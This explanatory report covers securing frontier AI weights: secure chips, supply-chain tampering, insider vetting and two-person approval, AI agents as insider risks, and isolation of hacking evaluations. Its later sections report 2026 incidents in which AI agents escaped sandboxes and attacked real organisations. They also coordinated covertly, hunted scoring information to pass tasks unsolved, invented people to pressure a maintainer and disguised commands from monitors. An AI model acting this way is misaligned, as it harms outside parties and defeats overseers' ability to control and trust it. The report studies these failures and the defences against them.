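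Training may be the harder case. On the B200, the slowdown comes entirely from encrypting data that the accelerators exchange, so bundling instructions would not remove it. A training run that normally takes 100 days would take roughly 10 to 15 days longer. That estimate comes from a single server, but a frontier run uses thousands of accelerators in many servers. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers, so the slowdown for a full frontier run is unknown, but they expect that traffic to be harder to protect efficiently.

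### Tampering before delivery

All these protections depend on the chip working as its manufacturer designed it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacture could install a backdoor that bypasses every other control. Altered firmware could disable both the barrier around the accelerator's memory and the attestation meant to reveal the change. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could sign malicious firmware that genuine chips would accept.

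An attacker can also tamper with the server around the chip instead of the chip itself. The Hacker News (2025) reported that an attacker could plant WireTap's interposer through the supply chain. The laboratory's own staff would then install the device, so guarding the building against intruders would not prevent the attack.

Under the draft SL5 standard, laboratories would test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests would check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestations are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Inspectors would also examine critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. These checks can detect counterfeit parts, an extra component on a circuit board or a security feature that doesn't work.

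Inspectors can easily miss a small change among a chip's billions of transistors. A test can confirm that a feature works, but it can't easily rule out a hidden function that a particular signal would activate. Sampling is also likely to miss rare tampering. In a hypothetical delivery of 10,000 accelerators, if an attacker has altered 10 and inspectors examine 100 at random, they have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding any, even if they always recognise an altered one.

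Supplier rules are meant to prevent tampering before parts reach the laboratory. Under the draft, a laboratory keeps a list of its suppliers, ranks them by how much damage they could do and assesses them continuously. Contracts extend the security requirements to subcontractors, and people who develop critical parts are screened. These rules should exclude careless suppliers and make parts easier to trace, but they offer less protection against an intelligence agency that recruits one well-placed engineer at a reputable company.

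Using several suppliers helps less with accelerators than with links between sites, where an attacker has to defeat both of the paired encryption devices. If a laboratory splits its work between two brands of accelerator, a backdoor in either could expose the weights on those chips. Few companies make accelerators suitable for frontier models, and the draft allows other safeguards where the market offers little choice. It also mentions the US government's Trusted Foundry programme for secure chip production, but private companies can use that only when they work on government contracts.

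### Why chips are the slowest control to change

An accelerator's security features must be in its design before tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. These features take years to develop, according to Thiergart and colleagues, whereas a company can rewrite its access rules in weeks and retrain its guards in months. Laboratories must therefore agree on the features with manufacturers while the chip's basic architecture is still open, or wait for another generation of chips.

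The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. That leaves little time for a new chip, and the draft lists the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question. Even after a better chip arrives, a laboratory may still own many older ones. It could reserve the new chips for its most dangerous model, but then it could no longer use the older ones to train or run that model.

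Manufacturers also have to satisfy customers who care more about speed than about protection against the most capable states. That trade-off can favor speed, as it did when Nvidia left Hopper's links unencrypted. Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends confidential computing to a whole rack, according to the company's *Confidential AI Solutions*. That should help with models too large for eight accelerators, but it doesn't by itself prevent physical tampering or composition attacks.

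## How far can insiders be vetted, watched and limited?

Secure chips can stop a server's administrator from reading the weights, but people still have to approve the code, hold the keys and repair the machines. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which summarises a US government research programme on tampered AI models, insiders already have the valid credentials and system knowledge that outside attackers have to work to get.

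### Four kinds of insider

**Careless employees** mean no harm. The Microsoft researchers who accidentally exposed confidential data are an example. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that US government definitions of insider risk include such employees, because the definitions cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly".

**Lone thieves** act for money, out of a grievance or on principle. They have the access their job gives them and little outside help.

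**Agents of a state** may have applied for the job on an intelligence service's instructions, or the service may have recruited or threatened them after they were hired. They can get help from the service's hackers, use its equipment and take their time.

Some insiders work for other companies, such as technicians at a cloud provider and contractors who label data or rate a model's answers. The laboratory often doesn't vet them.

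| Insider | Controls that help most | What defeats the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Careless employee | No standing access, a second approver | Approvers who agree without looking |
| Lone thief | Logging, egress limits, two-person approval | Small thefts that resemble normal work |
| Agent of a state | Separated duties, two-person approval, very few people with access | A second recruit, a deceived colleague or help from outside hackers |
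| Staff of other companies | Encryption with keys the laboratory holds, escorts, logging | Physical attacks on open machines, weak vetting by the employer |

"No standing access" means that nobody can open the weights by default. An engineer who needs them for a particular job requests access and gets it for perhaps an hour. Outside that period, a mistake, a stolen password or a moment of temptation won't expose the weights.

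Separation of duties divides a sensitive task among several people. For example, one engineer writes a program that can read the weights, another approves it, and neither can edit the logs. Logging makes a lone thief easier to identify and so more likely to be deterred, but it doesn't block a theft. It is less likely to deter agents who expect to be abroad before anyone reads the logs.

### When two people agree

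With two-person approval, a system refuses a command until a second authorised person agrees. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues apply this rule to operations on protected models and their encryption keys. One way to enforce it is to split a key so that neither person's part works alone. An administrator then cannot remove the rule by changing a setting.

Invented figures illustrate how much this helps. Suppose 20 people can approve a copy of the weights, and each has a 2 per cent chance of working for a hostile state. If one approval is enough, the state has a 33 per cent chance of being able to get it. If the company requires two approvals, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. Cutting the group to five people lowers it further, to about 0.4 per cent.

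These figures assume that each person's loyalty is independent of everyone else's. In practice, a recruit can tell the state which colleague is in debt, or persuade an honest colleague that a request is routine. If a lone recruit has a one-in-three chance of getting a second approval in this way, the risk with 20 people is about 15 per cent instead of 6. The NIST text behind the draft recommends rotating approvers to make collusion harder.

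Coercion is hard to spot, because a threatened employee may have a clean record and no complaint against the company. Two-person approval partly protects these employees, since they can truthfully tell a blackmailer that they can't copy the weights alone. But the blackmailer may ask for something smaller, such as a building plan or the name of the other approver.

### Three recent cases

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, stole trade secrets about the hardware and software of its AI supercomputers, not model weights. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) cites trial evidence that he uploaded more than two thousand pages to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During this time he was secretly negotiating to join one Chinese technology company, and he later founded another.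 In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

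On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). His lawyers argued at the trial that he "never used" the documents and never transferred or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*).

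On the facts the court accepted, Ding was closer to a lone thief than to a state agent. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The theft still went on for almost a year. Two thousand pages of text are only a few megabytes, so no practical egress limit would have stopped him. A better defence would have been an alert when an employee copied confidential documents to a personal account.

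The second case is still before the courts. On 9 October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer and accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the prosecutors' allegations. OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television, and concluded that it had been there for about two days. Cameras had recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no permission to enter it. The company later found a similar recorder in a bag with his wallet and ID.

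The complaint also alleges that he had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and executives' locations, according to Kanchwala (2026), *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*. He is charged with illegal eavesdropping, not espionage, and faces up to five years in prison. Ifeng reported in November 2026 that he had pleaded not guilty.

Controls on weight files would not protect against a microphone in a meeting room. Even with the monthly searches in RAND's SL3 benchmark, a company could miss one for weeks.

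In the third case, Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and, for about two of them, gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors didn't obtain any weights or customer data. The article mentions no criminal charges.

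A laboratory can have careful rules for its own staff and still give a much larger group access to its models with little supervision. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms on which contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. Outside firms vetted them, many with weak checks, and Anthropic has acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these firms. For eleven months, a software setting meant for internal use also switched off both the biological-weapons filters and the logging on these platforms. Anthropic later searched the raw transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

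### The five staff sensitivity levels

Thiergart and colleagues propose giving every job at a laboratory one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, depending on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. The company would review each job's level every year and whenever the duties change significantly. The draft standard outlines these main features and leaves the details to a separate document.

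| Level | Vetting | Duties the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary company access) | Detailed disclosure form, repeated checks every 18 months | Confidentiality, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | The same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and with references | Also accepts two-person approval and gives notice of travel |
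| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | The same as SenL-4, with repeated checks every 13 months | Also follows special rules for custodians and accepts restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire for US security clearance applicants. SenL-5 clearance lets staff enter a red zone without an escort. Any two-person approval for an operation on the weights must include at least one SenL-5 custodian.

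Monitoring also becomes stricter at each level. At the lowest two levels, it consists of occasional criminal-record checks and account audits. At SenL-5, the company closely watches how employees use the restricted systems. This close watch probably matters more than the repeated checks, which barely differ between levels. Over six years, a SenL-1 employee would go through four checks and a SenL-5 employee five.

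A central team combines information from the security, legal and personnel departments and can suspend an employee's access when warning signs appear. According to the NIST text behind this control, continuing disputes with colleagues and other signs of discontent precede some insider crimes. NIST also warns that using personnel records this way raises privacy concerns.

Most discontented employees never steal anything, so a monitoring team will mainly investigate innocent people. Suppose a company has 2,000 staff, two of whom are foreign agents, and monitoring flags one agent and 1 per cent of the honest staff each year. That is about 21 people, 20 of them innocent. If investigators treat them all as probable spies, honest employees will stop reporting their own mistakes and contacts, which the company needs to hear about.

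Restrictions on former employees address the knowledge they take with them. A company can cancel a custodian's password on the last day, but the custodian still knows how the defences work. Departing employees may also know algorithmic insights, which RAND considers much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and human expertise. Where the law allows, a contract can make an employee wait before joining a rival, but it offers little protection if the employee moves to a country whose courts won't enforce it.

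### What a private company cannot find out

Thiergart and colleagues call this system the strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearance, but doubt it is enough for SL5. A private employer can use only lawfully accessible sources, so it can't search intelligence files for an applicant's name. An applicant who lies on a private copy of the government form mainly risks losing the job, whereas lying on the government form itself is a federal crime.

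Ordinary background checks also assume that the applicant is a real person with a truthful history. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that such checks may not stop capable, state-backed applicants, and cites insider recruitment and deceptive remote-hiring schemes. Anthropic wrote in a filing with the US securities regulator that people using false identities had already tried to get jobs at the company, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

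Privacy law also limits vetting and monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question how much monitoring is feasible in states with strict rules, citing laws in California and Illinois. California, where several leading laboratories are based, regulates background investigations and employers' use of personal data. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects biometric data such as fingerprints, which high-security doors often use.

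The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* describes two ways, both still being developed, to vet people who can enter a weight enclave unescorted. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides whom to approve. The task force expects this to give the strongest assurance, but it may need a new law. The other is the SenL system, which laboratories can use on their own, although it would work much better if the government shared information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have.

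Government clearance would help, but it has failed badly before. Pistillo and colleagues list insiders who had authorised access to US secrets, including Robert Hanssen at the FBI, Ana Montes at the Defense Intelligence Agency and Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA. Hanssen spied for Moscow for about two decades. A laboratory that gets government vetting will still need controls that work when the vetting misses someone.

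### Screening by nationality

Foreign nationals make up a large share of AI researchers in the United States, and American companies find their histories particularly hard to check. Court and employment records may be closed or unreliable, and in some countries an enquiry could alert the intelligence service that the company is worried about. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled what would count as equivalent screening for non-US citizens or for offices abroad.

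Barring citizens of certain countries from a laboratory's most sensitive work would punish nearly all of them for something they haven't done. US employment law also generally forbids discrimination by national origin, with some exceptions for national security. A ban could drive skilled researchers to rival companies, or back to the country the laboratory fears, along with everything they know. It would also do nothing about an American recruit, and Hanssen, Montes and Snowden were all US citizens.

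Supporters of stricter screening can reply that the concern is a government's power over its citizens, not their loyalty. A state can threaten an employee's parents much more easily if they live within its borders than if they live in California. If a laboratory can't check someone's history, it hasn't vetted that person to the standard it applies to others. And a restriction on a few dozen custodians would leave most research jobs open to everyone.

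The risk of foreign pressure justifies asking staff about it, but not banning people because of their passport. A naturalised American may have relatives in the same city as a colleague who is still a foreign citizen, and that country's government can threaten both families. It is better to apply the same questions and duties to everyone who does the same job, as the sensitivity levels appear to do. The burden will still be heavier for people with family abroad, who have more contacts to report and records that are harder to verify. A laboratory can reduce the number of people affected by designing its systems so that very few jobs need direct access to the weights.

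The Ding case is also a reason not to assume that a foreign thief works for a foreign state. A jury found that he had meant to benefit China's government, but the judge found too little evidence to support that verdict.

### Recruits from the intelligence agencies

Laboratories are hiring people who have worked on espionage for governments. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies to watch its own staff in "internal risk" roles. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

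The companies are also dividing up their buildings. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees can't enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Former intelligence officers know how recruiters choose and approach their targets, which few software companies have had to learn, but they no longer have their agencies' legal powers or access to current files. Hiring them shows that the companies take the threat seriously. However, none of the companies has published evidence on how many hostile recruits its measures have caught or missed, so outsiders can't judge how well those measures work.

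### The dispute over cloud hosts

A laboratory that rents computers from a cloud provider relies on the provider's employees, whom it can't dismiss. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", so it is disputed how much protection the company promises against these employees.

In a public exchange about the policy, one critic argued that this exclusion could cover hundreds of people at the companies that host Anthropic's models, but conceded that the number might be only in the tens, depending on who has authorised access. Some of these people, particularly senior executives, work for competitors and have strong reasons to want the weights. The critic thought few readers of the policy would expect "insiders" to include people at other companies, and doubted that Anthropic was meeting its commitment.

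A member of Anthropic's staff replied that the standard covers partner employees who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. The staff member had the impression that the company is highly protected against such employees, but didn't know every detail of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls and said that the decision belonged to others. The staff member added that Anthropic could still treat a theft by someone outside the standard's scope as a security incident.

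The two sides therefore disagree partly about how many people at each host have authorised access to the weights. Anthropic and its hosts could clarify this by publishing a number, without naming anyone. But that number could miss people who are able to obtain the weights without authorised access. An executive may be able to order a subordinate to grant it, and someone with physical access to a server may be able to get around its protections, as attacks such as TEE.fail show.

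The word "sophisticated" is also ambiguous. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) gives the example of an insider who works with a foreign intelligence service, and reports that even leading developers admit they can't yet defend against such people. On that reading, an ordinary cloud technician becomes sophisticated once a spy agency recruits them, and a company's list of who has access wouldn't show the change.

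### AI agents as insiders

AI agents now do work that once required staff, often with similar permissions. Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that a model becomes an insider risk when it has authorised access and can cause harm, whether or not it intends to. Most US insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or to personnel, so programmes built on them may not cover AI.

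In experiments, models have sabotaged work, lied about their actions, secretly gained access to restricted tools and tried to copy their own weights. Pistillo and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean models will behave the same way in normal use. But they go too far when they call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. A model can't carry a drive out of the building, but the prospect of prison may not deter it, and a company may run thousands of copies of it at once.

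The SL5 draft names misaligned AI as an insider threat but leaves specific measures to a later version. Thiergart and colleagues expect many defences against states to work against misaligned AI too. For example, shielded racks could help block a hidden signal that an advanced model might try to send by varying its computer's electromagnetic emissions.

Some staff controls should carry over well to AI agents. An agent can receive access for one task and lose it immediately afterwards, a restriction that human staff may find inconvenient. A company can also log everything the agent does on its systems, but it should give the agent its own account. If the agent uses an engineer's password, its actions will be logged as the engineer's.

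Two-person approval works badly when both approvers are copies of the same model. If a flaw or a hidden instruction leads one copy to approve a theft, the other will probably approve it for the same reason. The second approver should be a person or a substantially different system, but a person who has to approve thousands of requests a day will soon stop reading them.

Vetting also has to change, because a model has no references or employment history. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing it under attack in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously and adding controls that still work if it evades both. They also want organisations to decide in advance which behaviour would lead them to revoke a model's access. That rule will be hard to enforce, because suspending a model that does much of a company's research stops every copy at once, whereas the company can carry on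 without one suspected employee.

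## Can dangerous models be tested in isolation?

Before a laboratory gives AI agents access to its systems, it needs to know what they could do with that access. Developers and outside evaluators measure models' hacking ability by having them attack practice targets, such as capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges (simulated networks that resemble those of real organisations). In 2026, models taking such tests for OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government also attacked, or tried to attack, real companies and people.

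Hacking tests need isolation partly because evaluators switch off the filters that block hacking in released products, which would otherwise hide what the model can do. Many of the models tested are also unreleased, so nobody yet knows how capable they are. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that these tests reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. At that scale, even very rare behaviour is likely to occur at least once.

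In most tests by outside evaluators, the model runs on its developer's servers, so its weights are outside the sandbox. The model receives the task through an API, an interface that lets programs send it requests, and replies with a command, such as an instruction to scan a machine. A program called a harness runs the command in the sandbox and returns the result. This cycle repeats, sometimes for more than a day. The sandbox restricts the model's actions, so if it fails, the immediate danger is an attack on someone else's computers, not the loss of the weights.

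### Five grades of isolation

| Grade | Open connections | What it contains | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with internet access | The internet, sometimes only approved sites | Attacks on the tester's own systems | Real people and companies are within reach |
| Sandbox that reaches only the model's API | The developer's servers | Attacks on outside systems, unless the sandbox has a flaw | No live websites, and tools must be installed beforehand |
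| Sandbox inside another | The developer's servers | A break-out from the inner sandbox | More machines and settings to maintain |
| Air-gapped cluster | None | Attacks on outside systems, even after a complete break-out | The tester needs the weights and accelerators to run them |
| Classified government facility | None to public networks | The same, plus secret test material | Few people can take part or see the results |

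**A sandbox with internet access** gives the most realistic results, because a human attacker would also look things up and download tools. Testers can restrict the model to approved websites, but many of the most useful sites let visitors post as well as read. A model that can download code from a public library may also be able to publish malicious code there, as one model did in 2026.

A sandbox that can connect only to the model's API removes that danger if it works as intended. The tester has to install all necessary software in advance, and a missing package can make a task impossible. The test may also underestimate a model that would do better with a search engine, though saved copies of web pages can partly make up for this. A shared service that fetches software on request is more convenient, but it gives the model something else to attack.

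Putting one sandbox inside another helps when the inner one has an unknown flaw. As with the security layers in RAND's benchmarks, the two sandboxes count as separate barriers only if no single flaw can defeat both. A second barrier also gives staff time to react, provided someone is watching.

An air-gapped cluster keeps a model from reaching outside systems, however good the model is at hacking. People still have to bring in software and take out results, so the cluster needs the same checks on drives and visitors as an air-gapped production network.

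**A classified facility** may use the same kind of air gap, but it also keeps the test secret. An examiner may need classified information to judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerously accurate, and even the questions could reveal what the government considers sensitive. This secrecy does not necessarily make a classified facility better than a well-built private cluster at containing a hacking agent.

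### Why an air gap needs another copy of the weights

A tester can't use a remotely hosted model under a true air gap, because every command the model sends crosses a network. Either the weights must move to the tester, or the tester must work in an isolated cluster at the developer's site.

Moving the weights creates another full copy to protect. Suppose thieves have a 2 per cent chance each year of stealing a model from its developer and a 10 per cent chance of stealing it from a small evaluator (invented figures). If the chances are independent, giving one evaluator a copy raises the total risk from 2 to about 12 per cent, and giving three evaluators copies raises it to about 29 per cent. Deleting each copy after a short test would reduce the risk, but the developer would have to trust that the evaluator had deleted it.

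The evaluator would also need enough accelerators to run a frontier model and staff who know how to serve it. Confidential computing could keep those staff from reading the weights, but attacks such as TEE.fail are easiest for someone with the server in their own building.

Testing a model at the developer's site avoids making an extra copy of the weights, and some proposals would place evaluators there permanently. But the evaluators then depend on the developer's machines and may have to show the developer their test questions, which makes the test less independent.

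An air gap at the evaluator's site reduces the risk of a stray attack but increases the risk of theft. For most hacking tests, two well-separated sandboxes with access only to the API are probably the better choice, because staff can stop a stray attack but can't recall stolen weights. The balance changes if a model can reliably break out of sandboxes, or if a single escape could do catastrophic harm.

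### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The 2026 incidents had three different causes. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, one of Anthropic's outside evaluators had left open a connection that both organisations believed was closed, and the UK institute had deliberately given its agents internet access.

OpenAI's ExploitGym tested whether agents could exploit particular software flaws. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or each other, but they could install software through a shared, internet-connected service on OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents combined previously unknown flaws in the service to get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

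OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. The company's network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then got around them through the shared service.

Agents also used the service to leave messages for each other. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had proposed upload limits in 2024. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test was scored, so that they could pass without solving their tasks.

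Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Most of them already had the answer they needed, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had found it.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop them:

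- In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message system and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, staff found that someone had taken control of it. They took it offline, repaired the flaws they knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet a day later.
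- On 19 July, an alert finally led the company to the wider attack. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

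METR's findings about the agents are more independent than OpenAI's own account but cover less. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems or the planned repairs. Because the roughly 1,300 transcripts they had were so long, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

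### The open connection at Anthropic's evaluator

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, run with the outside evaluator Irregular, Claude models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three organisations.

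The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The models could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped after concluding that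 the target was real.

In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. The incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and the same evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. It took the company about seven months to discover the January incident and about three months to discover the earliest of the other three, which dated from April. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the attacks.

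Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. It later concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence against it. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that it might cause harm but usually behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped only by luck, because it continued the attack in most replays.

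Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But evaluators can't rely on the models to stop when isolation fails. In a simulated copy of the software-library scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts behaviour in the real world.

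### Internet access by design at the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found its incident while it was still under way. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, attributes 19 unsanctioned actions to agents in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two.

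In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

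No agent escaped the sandbox or tried to attack the institute's own systems. The institute had given the agents internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and it had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. It had accepted these risks with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider them quickly enough as models improved.

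Badly designed tasks were part of the problem here too. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible within the intended limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so correcting the instructions would not have been enough.

### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the settings of the test environment. On 31 August, it announced that it had moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes. It had also added a classifier that detects escape attempts or unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

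Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to a set of rules that Anthropic itself follows. The table gives estimates of whether each rule would have prevented the incidents.

| Rule | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and Irregular | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow no outside connection except to the model's API | Probably, by removing the shared service | Yes | Yes, but with a less realistic test |
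| Check the isolation before every evaluation | No, the flaws were unknown | Yes | No, the access was intentional |
| Let the model probe the sandbox first | Possibly | Very likely | No |
| Confirm that each task is solvable | Would have removed much of the motive | Would have reduced the risk | Would have reduced the risk in some runs |
| State what is off limits | Would have reduced the risk | Would have reduced the risk | Would have reduced the risk |
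| Monitor each run live and stop violations | Probably | Probably | Probably |

Only the rules on connections and live monitoring would probably have prevented all three cases. Anthropic allows exceptions to the connection rule when a test needs the internet and both Anthropic and the evaluator decide they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted targets. The UK institute already restricted network access in its other evaluations and now requires staff to justify internet access each time.

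### Letting the model look for a way out

Under Anthropic's rules, the evaluator first has the model study the sandbox's settings for weaknesses and then tells it to try to escape. If the model succeeds, it must stop and report it. People supervise the test closely, and it runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Such a test would very likely have exposed the open connection at Irregular before the real tests began.

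A short probe is less useful for detecting ways out that a model rarely finds. If a model finds one in 1 run out of 1,000, a hundred probing runs would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, but an evaluation with 10,000 runs would almost certainly find it. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which shared what they learned. Anthropic therefore recommends extensive probing before any evaluation begins. The evaluator must also trust the model to report what it finds, so someone should check the network records.

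### Solvable tasks and clear limits

Evaluators must also confirm that each task has a solution. Agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is broken, as they did in parts of all three cases. Solvability can be hard to check because an evaluator may not know whether a software flaw is exploitable until someone has exploited it. OpenAI is taking a complementary approach by training its models to stop safely, or ask for clarification, when a task seems impossible.

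Each prompt must state which targets and actions are allowed. Anthropic wants evaluators to give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. If a statement about the environment turns out to be false, the model may treat real systems as part of the exercise.

Some evidence suggests that instructions help. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. OpenAI found that the instructions and harness from its commercial products made models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. But many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had recognised that the attack was outside their task, so instructions can't replace a barrier.

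### Watching the test as it runs

A monitor can stop an attack that the other rules fail to prevent. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. Another set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they would have treated the model's claim that nothing was real as true.

Agents may also falsify the records that a monitor reads. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents disguised at least one command as a different one, though always on a small scale. Anthropic's rules require evaluators to monitor network activity as well as the model's reasoning and actions. This is sensible, particularly if the model cannot access the equipment that records the traffic.

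OpenAI is adding two layers of network isolation, one around each sandbox and one around the wider cluster. It will bar high-risk work from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a controlled service that provides cached content. This addresses the route its agents used in July, but the new service will need the same scrutiny as the old one. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity that triggered it.

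Anthropic's rules depend on outside organisations keeping their commitments, but its announcement does not mention inspections or penalties. The misunderstanding with Irregular also shows that two partners can both be wrong about the same connection, even when they are willing to cooperate.

### What governments disclose about classified tests

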